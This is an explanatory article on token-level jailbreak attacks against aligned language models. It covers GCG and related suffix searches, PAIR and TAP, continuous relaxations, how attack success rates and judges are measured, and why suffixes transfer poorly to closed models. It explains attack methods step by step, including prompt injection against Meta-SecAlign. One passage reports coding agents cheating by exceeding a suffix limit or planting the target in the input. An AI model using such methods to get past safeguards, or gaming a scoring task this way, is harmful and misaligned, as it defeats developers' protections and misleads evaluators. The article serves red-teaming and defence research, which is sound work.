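# Token-level attacks on aligned language models: why they are hard to defend against, and why success with the weights does not carry over to closed models

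## Aligned models, adversarial strings and what an attacker can see

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies that offer these models as chatbots train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. An aligned model is one trained to refuse harmful requests and follow its developer's rules. "Alignment" also has wider meanings, but *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses the word in this narrow sense, which is common among people who build language models.

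A jailbreak is an input that makes an aligned model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. Many jailbreaks are readable text, such as a story, a role to play or a plea. An adversarial suffix is a short, often unreadable string that an attacker finds by computer search and adds to the end of a request. An attacker who has a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour) can often find such a string for that model. The same string works much less often on closed models, whose owners keep the weights private and sell access over the internet.

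### Tokens, refusals and suffixes

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, typically tens of thousands of them. It converts each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and uses these lists to compute the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

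Embeddings are continuous, so an attacker with the weights can calculate how the output would change if an embedding moved slightly. But the points between two tokens' embeddings don't correspond to any text, so an attacker who can only enter text has to swap whole tokens. Someone attacking an image classifier can instead change every pixel slightly. Searching over sequences of whole tokens is called discrete optimisation.

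Refusal training comes after a model has learned from a very large body of text. Developers show the model examples of good replies and reward the kinds of reply they prefer, until the most likely reply to a harmful request is a refusal message, an apology followed by a statement that the model cannot help.

Suppose, as a harmless stand-in, that a developer has trained a model to refuse requests for pancake recipes. A user types "Give me a pancake recipe" and receives an apology. An attacker adds a suffix to this request, making it "Give me a pancake recipe violet )) stair under:: nine copper". (This suffix is invented and does nothing.) The model also receives text that the attacker does not control, such as the developer's standing instructions and the markers that separate one speaker from another. The attacker must find a suffix that makes a recipe more probable than an apology.

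The suffix can look as odd as the attacker likes. Attacks on images usually have to be small enough that a person won't notice them, but Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, point out that no person checks the input to a chatbot. They propose measuring text attackers by their computing budget instead, meaning the number of times they can run the model.

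Prompt injection is a related problem in which an outsider works against the user, rather than the user against the developer as in a jailbreak. The outsider hides text in material that a model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the text makes the model act against the user's wishes. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a page and get a poem because the page contained a hidden instruction to write one. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C dates the term to 2022 and says the problem arises because current models enforce no security boundary between a developer's instructions and untrusted content. Attackers can use the same search methods for jailbreaks and prompt injection.

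### What the attacker can see

Security researchers sort attacks partly by what the attacker knows. The US standards institute does so in its taxonomy, NIST (2025), and a presentation by Vassilev on the institute's site divides that knowledge into white-box, grey-box and black-box. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, spell out three corresponding levels for language models:

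- White-box: the attacker has the weights, can watch the model's internal states and can compute gradients, which show how any output would respond to small changes in the input.
- Grey-box: the attacker can send any input and sees scores, such as the probability of each possible next token, but has neither weights nor gradients.
- Black-box: the attacker can send any input and sees only the text that comes back.

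The names for these levels are not settled. Nasr and colleagues count the middle level as black-box, and Jain and colleagues use "grey-box" for settings where some parts of the system, such as the model's parameters or a detection filter, stay secret.

The term "black-box attack" is confusing because it covers two very different procedures. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the string on a surrogate model, whose weights are available, and then sends the finished string to the target. The attacker learns nothing from the target while building the string, so success depends on whether the two models share a weakness. In a query attack, the attacker sends an attempt to the target itself, reads the reply, changes the attempt and tries again. Success then depends on how informative the replies are and how many tries the attacker gets. A query attack also produces failed attempts that the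 target's owner could notice.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) reports both direct and transferred attacks on GPT-4. The direct attack, which queried GPT-4 itself, succeeded on 48% of requests. When prompts that had worked on Vicuna, a small open model, were sent to GPT-4 unchanged, 27% worked. The two percentages have different bases, since the first covers all requests and the second only prompts that had already succeeded on Vicuna. Still, a lower rate is what one would expect when the attacker can't use GPT-4's responses to refine the prompts.

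### The attack classes

A survey by Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) lists 116 distinct jailbreak attacks. Most of the evidence on whether protection against one kind of attack extends to others concerns five broad classes.

Gradient-guided token search needs white-box access. The standard example is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG; Zou et al., 2023), which uses gradients to shortlist promising token swaps.

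Gradient-free token search uses scores instead of gradients. A beam search keeps a handful of the best partial strings, extends each by a token, scores the results and again keeps only the best. Genetic methods instead combine and mutate candidate strings. The class has no sharp boundary, since the genetic method AutoDAN produces prompts that read as ordinary language.

In the third class an attacker model, itself a language model, writes natural-language prompts. Chao and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). It runs in a loop:

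1. The attacker model writes a candidate prompt.
2. The target replies.
3. A judge, which is another program, decides whether the reply amounts to a jailbreak.
4. If it does not, the prompt, the reply and the verdict go back to the attacker model, which writes a new candidate.

Chao and colleagues ran 30 such conversations of up to three rounds for each request, so PAIR could send the target at most 90 prompts per request. Its successful attacks on GPT-4 took about 24 prompts on average, whereas GCG, by their count, uses around 256,000 model evaluations per request. PAIR succeeded on 88% of requests to Vicuna, but only 4% to Llama 2 and none to Claude 2.

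*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) turns PAIR's single line of conversation into a tree. In its method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), the attacker model writes several variations of each prompt, and an evaluator model discards those unlikely to work before the target sees them. The evaluator then scores the target's replies to the remaining prompts, and only the highest-scoring prompts are kept for the next round. Without branching and pruning, TAP is roughly the same as PAIR. In tests on GPT-4 Turbo, limiting TAP to one variation per round reduced its success rate from 84% to 48%. When only pruning was removed, the success rate stayed within 12 points of the full method's, but the number of queries nearly doubled.

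Like PAIR, attacks that use reinforcement learning have a language model propose the prompts. PAIR's attacker model keeps the same weights throughout and only gets a longer conversation as input each round. In the version that Nasr and colleagues built, each score also updates the attacker model's weights, so it becomes more likely to write the kind of prompt that has scored well.

The last class is human attackers. Nasr and colleagues recruited more than 500 through an online contest and observed that skilled people still routinely outperform the automated methods.

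### Counting successes

Researchers usually measure attacks by the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests, or of injection attempts, on which an attack works according to a stated judge. The name is slightly misleading. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that the rate counts goals, not attempts, and that researchers often count a goal as met if any one of many attempts succeeds.

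The number of attempts can account for much of an attack's reported success. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts give about 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison on Llama 2 in which a method that varies the model's sampling settings scored 89% and GCG scored 31%. The sampling method had drawn 392 replies per request, and GCG had drawn one. The researchers also sent harmful requests without any attack to a smaller Llama 2 model, fifty times each at a very high randomness setting, and got at least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. The success rate of a transfer attack that sends one string once is therefore not comparable with that of a query attack with a budget of ninety attempts.

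The judge matters at least as much. An early method, still in use, searches the reply for stock refusal phrases and counts it as a jailbreak if it contains none. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) prints one such list, including "I'm sorry", "I cannot" and "As an AI". The method is free and always gives the same result for the same reply, which helps explain why *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses it as the main measure for about 215,000 replies, with a language-model judge as a check. But a reply can avoid every phrase on the list and still be useless. In the pancake example, "pancake flat round pancake yes" would count as a success.

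Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, built a judge that asks whether the reply would actually help. A language model marks whether the reply is a refusal, and how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The formula is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

so that a refusal and a vacuous answer both score zero. They compared this judge and several older ones with human ratings of 1,361 replies. Phrase matching overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on average on the 0-to-1 scale, and its ranking of 17 jailbreak methods ran, on the whole, opposite to the human ranking (a correlation of −0.39). The new judge overstated by 0.01 and correlated at 0.85.

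Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much this can alter a comparison between attack classes. They ran eight attacks on three small open models, with 50 requests each, and applied three judges. The rates below are for four of the attacks, averaged over the three models.

| Attack | No refusal phrase found | Trained classifier | Judge using StrongREJECT criteria |
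|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Persuasive rewriting | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Translation goes from almost always succeeding to almost never. When Nguyen and colleagues read the final replies from one model, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. PAIR beats GCG by 25 points under phrase matching but trails it by six under the third judge. The six-point gap is weak evidence, because PAIR had only nine replies per request in this test and nobody had checked that judge against human labels. Still, the first column alone would mislead a reader about which attacks produce harmful answers.

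Judge error also distorts the gap between white-box success and transfer. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation for a single attempt: if the true success rate is a, a judge will on average report

(share of real successes it catches) × a + (share of failures it wrongly passes) × (1 − a)

Chao and colleagues compared the phrase-matching rule with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 replies. The rule caught 84% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 23% of the other replies as jailbreaks. If those error rates held everywhere, a true success rate of 90% on the surrogate would be measured as 78%, and a true rate of 2% on the closed model would be measured as 24%. In practice the error rates vary with the attack and the target, and Chouldechova and colleagues warn that unreadable suffixes may provoke confused replies that such judges wrongly count as jailbreaks.

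### Two open questions

Strings that work on the model they were built on often fail on others. In 2023 Zou and colleagues found a working suffix for 99 of 100 requests on Vicuna-7B. When they sent suffixes built on two Vicuna models unchanged to closed models, the suffixes worked on about 34% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude 2. Chao and colleagues saw 4% on a later version of GPT-4. White-box success rates also vary between studies. On the same Llama 2 model, Zou and colleagues report 56% for GCG and Chao and colleagues report 2%, with different requests and a different judge. The gap between Vicuna and the closed models is too wide for measurement alone to explain, but its exact size is hard to interpret without knowing the set-up.

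A model that withstands one class of attack may not withstand others. Mia and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model that complied with only 2.5% of harmful requests when they were asked plainly. On a separate set of 50 requests, nine attacks succeeded 34% of the time on average. GCG never succeeded, while PAIR succeeded 22% of the time, TAP 40% and AutoDAN 76%. Testing with GCG alone would have made the model look safe, though this is only one model and one test.

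## How a token-by-token search finds a working string

GCG's failure on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct could mean that no short suffix makes the model comply, or that many do and the search missed them. Judging between these explanations requires knowing how the search works and how effective it is.

### A number to minimise

An attacker who tries suffixes at random learns very little, because nearly all of them fail and a failure doesn't show how close the suffix came to working. To guide the search, the attacker needs a number that falls as the suffix improves, even while the model is still refusing.

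Zou and colleagues get this number by choosing a target text, the opening of a compliant reply, and computing how likely the model is to begin with it. For the pancake request, the target could be "Sure, here is a pancake recipe". The token-forcing loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the target consists of the tokens t₁ to t_H, the loss is

L = −log p(t₁ | input) − log p(t₂ | input, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | input, t₁ … t_{H−1})

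where the input contains the request, the suffix and the surrounding text that the attacker can't change.

Suppose the target has seven tokens. The model gives the first a probability of 0.01 and, once the first is in place, gives each of the others 0.9. The loss is then about 5.2. A suffix that raises the first probability to 0.5 brings the loss down to 1.3, and the model now produces the whole target about 27% of the time. The attacker knows the target in advance, so a single run of the model over the input and the target yields all seven probabilities. (Some papers average over the tokens instead of adding them up, so losses from different papers may be on different scales.)

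The target covers only the opening of the reply because a model that begins with harmful text tends to continue with it, as Carlini, Nasr and colleagues found in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023). Forcing a complete answer would be harder and of little use, since many different answers would satisfy the attacker. Forcing only the word "Sure" is too weak. Zou and colleagues point out that a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely, so they use a target that repeats the request.

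Still, the loss measures only the opening of the reply. In *TAO-Attack*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe replies in which the model starts with the target text and then refuses or writes something harmless.

### From HotFlip to GCG

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰ possible 20-token suffixes, or about 10⁹⁰, which is too many to try. Changing just one token of the current suffix still gives about 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 candidates, and computing the loss of each takes a run of the model.

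Most of these attacks use a shortcut that comes from *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017). *HotFlip* describes an attack on a program that read news stories character by character and sorted them into four topics. Such a program receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet, where the current character's entry is 1 and all others are 0. Replacing a character moves the 1 to a different entry. The gradient with respect to this list estimates how the loss would respond to raising each entry, so subtracting the old character's gradient value from the new one's estimates how the swap would change the loss. Running the program forwards once and backwards once gives estimates for every possible swap at every position. On average, the attack needed to change only about 4% of a story's characters to get it misclassified.

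The same calculation works for a language model's tokens. Multiplying a token's one-hot vector by the model's embedding table gives the token's embedding. If ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at some position, then swapping the token there has the score

predicted change in loss = (e_new − e_old) · ∇L

where e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the old and new tokens. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Xu and colleagues derive this score as a first-order Taylor expansion, which means that it treats the loss as a straight slope around the current embedding. At any one position e_old is the same for all candidates, so ranking them by the one-hot gradient alone gives the same order.

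AutoPrompt, published by Shin and colleagues in 2020, brought the method to prompts for language models. According to Zou and colleagues, AutoPrompt picks one position at each step and tests replacements only there, while GCG tests replacements across all positions at once. They were surprised by how much this seemingly minor change helped. With the same number of tests per step, GCG made Llama 2 output an exact harmful string in 57% of cases and AutoPrompt in 3%. On Vicuna the figures were 88% and 25%. The gap was narrower when the task was only to get a harmful request answered, at 56% against 45% on Llama 2 and 99% against 95% on Vicuna.

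### One step of GCG

The attacker starts with a meaningless suffix, such as a row of exclamation marks, and repeats the following step, described here with the numbers Zou and colleagues used.

1. Run the model forwards and backwards once on the current suffix. This gives a score for each of the 640,000 single swaps.
2. At each of the 20 positions, shortlist the 256 tokens with the best scores.
3. Make 512 copies of the suffix. In each copy, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random one from that position's shortlist.
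4. Run the model on all 512 copies and compute the true loss of each.
5. Keep the copy with the lowest loss as the new suffix.

The shortlists hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 swaps, and each step tests at most a tenth of them, which is less than a thousandth of all possible single-token swaps. Over 500 steps, the search computes 512 × 500 = 256,000 true losses, while testing all of them at every step would take 320 million. The search is greedy because it takes the best swap it tested without considering how that affects later steps. It also doesn't compare the new suffix's loss with the old one's, so the loss can rise from one step to the next.

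Zou and colleagues also built single suffixes meant to work on many requests. The search sums the losses and gradients from several requests and adds a new request only once the suffix works on the earlier ones. One suffix built on 25 requests worked on 84% of 100 new requests to Llama 2. The search can also sum gradients from several models that share a vocabulary, and Zou and colleagues used this method to make the suffixes they tried on closed models.

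### Where the gradient misleads

The score is reliable for small changes in a token's embedding, but swapping one token for another rarely makes a small change. For example, a model might have embeddings that are single numbers and a loss of L(e) = (e − 1)². The current token is at e = 0, where the loss is 1 and the gradient is −2, and two other tokens are available.

| Candidate | Predicted change in loss | True change in loss |
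|---|---|---|
| Token at 3 | 3 × (−2) = −6 | 4 − 1 = +3 |
| Token at 0.9 | 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 | 0.01 − 1 = −0.99 |

The token at 3 gets the better score even though it makes the loss worse. The predicted fall of 6 is impossible, because the loss starts at 1 and can't go below zero. The slope at position 0 doesn't reflect the rise in loss after position 1, so the further away a token is, the less reliable its score is.

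This is why GCG computes true losses in its fourth step. If it tests both tokens, it keeps the one with a true loss of 0.9. But it tests only tokens from the shortlist, and a vocabulary of 32,000 may contain enough distant tokens with misleadingly good scores to keep a better token off the shortlist.

Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, so a token can score well even when most of the move towards it is sideways. Suppose the loss falls fastest along the first of two axes, with a slope of 1. A token 3 units along that axis and 4 units to the side scores better than one 2 units straight along it. Xu and colleagues therefore shortlist the tokens closest to the downhill direction and only then favour larger steps. (This would not help in the one-dimensional example, where both tokens lie in the same direction.) Their full method, which also changes the loss to penalise late refusals,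 succeeded on 100% of requests to Llama 2, against 54% for GCG. An earlier GCG variant also reached 100% in that test without this shortlisting.

Another weakness of GCG is that it keeps the candidate with the lowest loss. In *TACS*, Xiao (2026) ran GCG for 500 steps on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that after about step 350 the loss kept falling but the success rate hardly changed. Xiao kept GCG's method of proposing candidates and changed only how the search chooses among them. The new rule gives extra weight to the first words of the reply and estimates how much the next step could improve on each candidate. With the same number of steps and candidates, GCG's suffix worked on 20.5% of 200 requests, while the suffix from the new rule worked on 96%. Testing this model with GCG alone would therefore have greatly overstated its resistance to suffixes.

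### Searching between the tokens

Another family of methods, called continuous relaxations, drops the requirement that each position hold a whole token during the search and restores it at the end. Some move the suffix's embeddings freely. Others give each position a mixture of tokens, say 60% of one and 40% of another, and feed the model the weighted average of their embeddings. Either way, ordinary gradient descent can adjust all 20 positions at once, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass instead of 512 tests.

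An attacker who can feed embeddings straight into a model can use the optimized embeddings as they are, and developers can use such attacks in training because they take little compute. An attacker who has to type text must round the embedding at each position to that of a real token, which can undo the attack. In the toy example, gradient descent finds the minimum at e = 1, where the loss is zero. The nearest token is at 0.9, so rounding raises the loss only slightly. Without that token, the nearest one would be the original token at 0, and rounding would return the loss to its starting value.

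In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) saw much the same thing in real models. They optimised a single embedding that, placed before a maths question, kept a model producing words like "Wait" and "But" so that it never finished its answer. It worked on all of the first 50 questions they tried. When they rounded it to the nearest token, the loss typically returned to its level before optimisation. They then added random noise during the search, hoping to find an embedding that would still work after rounding. The search succeeded even with noise ten times the typical spread of the model's embedding values, but the result still failed after rounding. They also tried rounding every 300 steps and then resuming, but the loss jumped each time and the jumps did not shrink. These tests are a hard case for relaxation, though, because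 they used only one token. With 20 tokens, far more combinations might work.

Researchers have found several ways to reduce the damage from rounding. *Step by Step Loss Goes Very Far* (2023) rounds one token at a time and re-optimises the remaining positions after each, so that they can make up for the error. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Çakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) starts with loose mixtures of tokens and gradually lowers a temperature setting, which pushes each mixture towards a single token before the final rounding.

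Chacko, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models Using Regularized Relaxation*, observe that most of a model's token embeddings cluster around their average. They therefore add a penalty that pulls the suffix's embeddings towards that average, where real tokens are close by. The penalty raised the success rate after rounding from 19.5% to 58.5% on Vicuna, but only from 33% to 40.5% on Llama 2.

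The most elaborate of these methods, from *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024), treats each position in the suffix as a list of weights over the vocabulary. After each gradient step, it makes two corrections. The first moves the list to the nearest one whose weights are all non-negative and add up to 1, which sets most weights to exactly zero. The second limits how spread out the weights may be, measured by 1 − (w₁² + w₂² + …), which is 0 for a single token and 0.5 for an even mixture of two. The method then rounds each position to a single token, computes the loss of the resulting suffix and keeps the best one so far. In one example, the two corrections cut the possibilities at each position from about 65,000 to 10.

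With 60 seconds of computing per request on Vicuna, this method succeeded on 87% of requests and GCG on 83%, judged by whether the response contained refusal phrases. An older relaxation from 2021, the Gradient-based Distributional Attack (GBDA), succeeded on 40%. GBDA also lowers a temperature, which makes the samples it draws look like single tokens, but nothing pushes the underlying mixture to settle on one. Even with their corrections, Geisler and colleagues sometimes needed many steps before a rounded suffix improved, and they conclude that working strings of real tokens are much harder to find than working mixtures.

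Chacko and colleagues reimplemented Geisler and colleagues' method, which had no public code, and measured a success rate of 8.5% on Llama 2. In the same comparison, GCG reached 13.5%, below the 56% that Zou and colleagues report for that model. Chacko and colleagues ran half as many steps and used a stricter judge. Because test setups differ like this, one can't rank the methods by comparing success rates from the papers that introduced them.

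### Comparing searches at equal cost

Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) compared 14 search methods under uniform conditions in *TROPT*, an open-source collection of such methods released in June 2026. They tested the methods on four open models with between 8 and 26 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They ran each method three times on each of 15 harmful requests. Each run was limited to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, about as many as one run of the original GCG takes. They then ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached.

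Two variants of GCG ranked best. PAL, which changes how GCG samples its candidates, had an average rank of about 3, and MAC, which smooths the gradient over successive steps, averaged about 3.5. GCG itself averaged about 4.5, and PAL's lead over it was statistically significant. HotFlip came last by a clear margin. GBDA, PEZ (another early relaxation) and two beam-search methods were also near the bottom, although some of the beam searches stopped after using less than a tenth of their budget. The ranking by loss closely matched a ranking by how harmful the replies were, with a correlation of 0.90. It also held for a different task, planting passages in a search engine's collection so that they come up for chosen queries.

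RAL ranked about fifth, level with GCG. It is PAL with the gradient replaced by random numbers, so its shortlists are random too. Its similar rank suggests that much of GCG's success comes from testing hundreds of candidates and keeping the best, and less from the gradient than its name implies. PAL with a real gradient ranks about two places higher, so the gradient still helps. But an attacker who sees only scores could run RAL, so grey-box access can be enough for a search about as strong as GCG if the target allows enough queries.

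Ben-Tov and Sharif also tested eight proposed improvements to the rest of the attack on Gemma-3-12B, scoring each suffix on 100 requests it had not been built for. Changing the loss did not consistently help. Replacing the usual "Sure, here is" target with a reply from a jailbroken copy of the same model raised the median score by more than half. A human-written prompt template scored highest, but mostly because of the template rather than the optimised string inside it, so the success rate of an "optimised" attack can depend heavily on parts that were not optimised.

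Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that GCG succeeded much less often on larger models. With GPT-4o as the judge, it succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, 39.9% to a Llama model with 1 billion and 4.0% to GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with 20 billion. They suggest that larger models have more complicated loss surfaces, on which the search gets stuck more easily.

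This is weak evidence about model size, because the three models come from three developers who trained them differently, and GPT-OSS-20B also reasons before it replies. Tan and colleagues also ran a small search, testing 100 candidates per step for 200 steps. The total of 20,000 is less than 8% of the number in Zou and colleagues' set-up. The kind of request also mattered, since requests for harmful code succeeded three times as often on GPT-OSS-20B, at 12.3%.

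Tan and colleagues' results on judges are firmer because they scored the same attacks in two ways. On the Qwen model, the success rate was 93.3% under the refusal-phrase rule and 62.6% under GPT-4o. The rule failed completely on GPT-OSS-20B because that model's reasoning text rarely contains the stock refusal phrases. They also tried a version of GCG that sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape dead ends. Its success rate was higher than standard GCG's under the phrase rule (73.6% against 68.7% on the Llama model) but barely different under GPT-4o.

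### Agents that write the search

If small changes to GCG make such a difference, a program that tries many changes might find better ones than people have. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues tested this in *Claudini* (March 2026) with AI coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. They gave each agent the code and results of more than 30 published attacks, and a script that scored new attacks on a fixed computing budget. The agent read the results, wrote a new search method, ran it, studied the outcome and started again, without human intervention. The agents wrote algorithms that search for attack prompts, whereas PAIR's attacker model writes the prompts itself.

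The first target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open OpenAI model that other systems use to label messages as safe or unsafe. An attack succeeded if a 30-token suffix made the model label a harmful request as safe. The agents developed their methods on one request, and the researchers then tested the methods on 40 others, all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They did two separate runs of 100 attempts each.

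| Method | Success on the 40 test requests | Loss on the test requests | Loss on the development request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's method, second run | 80% | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Agent's method, first run | 75% | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| I-GCG (best earlier method) | 48% | 0.91 | 0.02 |
| MAC | 40% | 1.02 | 0.03 |
| TAO | 30% | 1.23 | 0.01 |

The earlier methods reached almost zero loss on the development request but did much worse on the others. The agents' methods did worse on the development request but got only slightly worse on the new ones. The 80% success rate is probably slightly too high, because the researchers report whichever method in each run had the highest success rate on those same 40 requests. But two independent runs produced quite different methods and similar results, so luck is unlikely to explain a lead of around 30 points.

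In the second experiment, the agents had to make models output ten random tokens using only a 15-token input. Random targets have no meaning for a method to exploit, so only better searching helps. For comparison, the researchers used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to try 100 settings for each of the 25 best published methods. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best tuned method reached a loss of 1.70 on the targets used for development and 2.45 on new ones. Claude's best method reached 0.12 and 0.26. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight Chinese model, did about as well as Claude, with 0.28 and 0.24.

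The researchers then applied these methods, unchanged, to prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to ignore instructions in untrusted text. The attack had to make the model print the word "Hacked" instead of doing what the user asked. The best methods from Claude and from Kimi worked in all 50 test cases, compared with 82% for the best tuned earlier method. The search algorithm carried over from the small models, but it built every string afresh with Meta-SecAlign's own gradients, so this is not a transfer attack.

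The result also suggests that size does not protect a model. Claude's method succeeded 84% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, less often than on the 70-billion version. The attack on the larger model was given ten times as much compute, but each run of that model takes about nine times as much, so the number of runs was similar.

Most of the agents' progress came from recombining known methods. In the first run on the safeguard model, Claude combined MAC's smoothed gradients with the direction-first scoring of Xu and colleagues. Its best method for random targets merged two versions of a relaxation called ADC, which moves gradually from mixtures of tokens to single tokens, and added gradient rescaling. So relaxations can be among the strongest searches, even though the two older ones ranked low in Ben-Tov and Sharif's comparison. The few new ideas were mostly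 ways to get a stalled search moving again, such as changing some tokens at random when the loss stops falling.

Both models reached much lower losses when they had the library of earlier attacks. Claude's best loss on random targets was 0.12 with the library and 2.12 when the researchers gave it only GCG and an internet connection. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the losses were 1.06 and 6.03. Without the library, Claude found one published method online, while GPT-5.5 mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings.

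The agents also sometimes cheated. Late in one run, Claude began lengthening the suffix beyond the limit and starting each search from the previous best string. This lowered the development loss but did not help on the held-out test requests. GPT-5.5 noticed that it could put the random target into the starting input, where the model would repeat it. Panfilov and colleagues excluded that version from their main comparison.

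All of the agents' methods need the target's gradients, so someone who can only send text to a closed model can't run them on it. Panfilov and colleagues see limited potential for serious misuse. But they show that the published attacks were well short of the best available, even in the white-box setting, where attackers have full access to the model.

### When a search fails

In 2023, shortly before GCG appeared, Carlini and colleagues tested the two leading search methods of the time on Vicuna, trying to make it produce toxic words. With the attack tokens placed after the question, one method succeeded 8% of the time and the other 1%. To find out whether these low rates were due to alignment training or weak attacks, they set up cases in which brute force had already shown that a working input existed. The attacks failed on these cases too. Later that year, GCG found working suffixes for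 99 of 100 harmful requests to Vicuna.

When Zou and colleagues used GCG to search for a separate suffix for each request to Llama 2, they succeeded on 56% of requests. But the single suffix they had built on 25 requests worked on 84% of new ones. Unless the new requests were much easier, working suffixes must have existed for many of the requests where the separate searches failed.

The random-target task is the cleanest test of the search because a solution is known to exist, since fifteen tokens can hold the ten target tokens and an instruction to repeat them. On the Qwen model, the strongest published method with its original settings still ended with a loss of 4.02 on new targets. Tuning reduced the loss to 2.45, and Claude's method reduced it to 0.26. The model was the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the search.

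Working suffixes may not exist for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or GPT-OSS-20B on the requests where GCG failed, since a model that resisted all suffixes would give the same result. But a GCG run tests at most 256,000 of 10⁹⁰ possible strings, and other searches with the same compute budget have repeatedly found suffixes that GCG missed. A success rate near zero is informative only if the same search, with the same compute budget, can find solutions the tester already knows exist.

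## The view that models share one weakness, so strings transfer

On one view, aligned models share a weakness because they learn from much the same text and their developers teach them to refuse in much the same way. A string that disables refusal in one model should therefore often disable it in others, and low transfer rates would mostly reflect poor surrogate models and weak searches.

### The 2023 transfer experiment

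Zou and colleagues built the suffixes they sent to closed models with the version of GCG that sums the loss over several requests and models:

total loss(s) = Σₘ Σⱼ Lₘ(xⱼ, s)

Here Lₘ(xⱼ, s) is the loss of model m on request xⱼ followed by the suffix s. With four models and 25 requests, the sum has 100 terms. A suffix that exploits a quirk of one model lowers only 25 of them, so the search favours suffixes that work on all four.

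They built three suffixes this way. Two came from separate runs on Vicuna-7B and Vicuna-13B, and the third came from a run that also included two models from Guanaco, another open family. They tested the suffixes on five closed models, using 388 requests that the search had not used.

| Closed model | Request alone | Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | Any of four strings |
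|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 34.3% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 34.5% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 2.6% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

The last column counts a request as a success if any of the three suffixes works, or if a longer string made by joining them does. These are the highest figures, but they describe an attacker with four tries. The attacker had even more chances against PaLM 2, where one compliant reply out of eight counted as a success. The joined string had a higher success rate than the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix on GPT-3.5 (79.6%) but a lower one on GPT-4 (24.2%), because GPT-4's replies were often requests for clarification.

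The strings also tended to succeed on the same requests. If each string's success on GPT-4 were independent of the others', three of them (the better Vicuna suffix, the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix, and the joined string) would together have succeeded on 65% of requests. All four together succeeded on only 46.9%, so some requests must have been easier than others, whichever string the attacker used.

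In 2023 this was strong evidence of a common weakness, because the surrogates had at most 13 billion parameters and the suffixes worked even on models that split text into different tokens. But Zou and colleagues cautioned that Vicuna had been trained on replies from ChatGPT, so it was partly an imitation of GPT-3.5, the model on which the suffixes worked best. Research on image classifiers had already found that attacks transfer better between a model and its imitation than between independent models. They suggested testing this explanation by training similar imitations of Claude and GPT-4 and seeing whether transfer improved.

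### Making a surrogate more like its target

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, carried out a version of that test on open models. They first needed a measure of how alike two models are. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that a model represents most similarly, judging by its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute for each token. The similarity of two models is then

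similarity = (neighbour pairs found in both models) / (neighbour pairs found in either)

They applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, sent the resulting 10,329 prompts to 20 open models of 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, and sampled ten replies to each. When two models were very similar, a prompt's average score on one was always a good guide to whether the prompt would work on the other. When they were less similar, the score was sometimes a good guide and sometimes a poor one.

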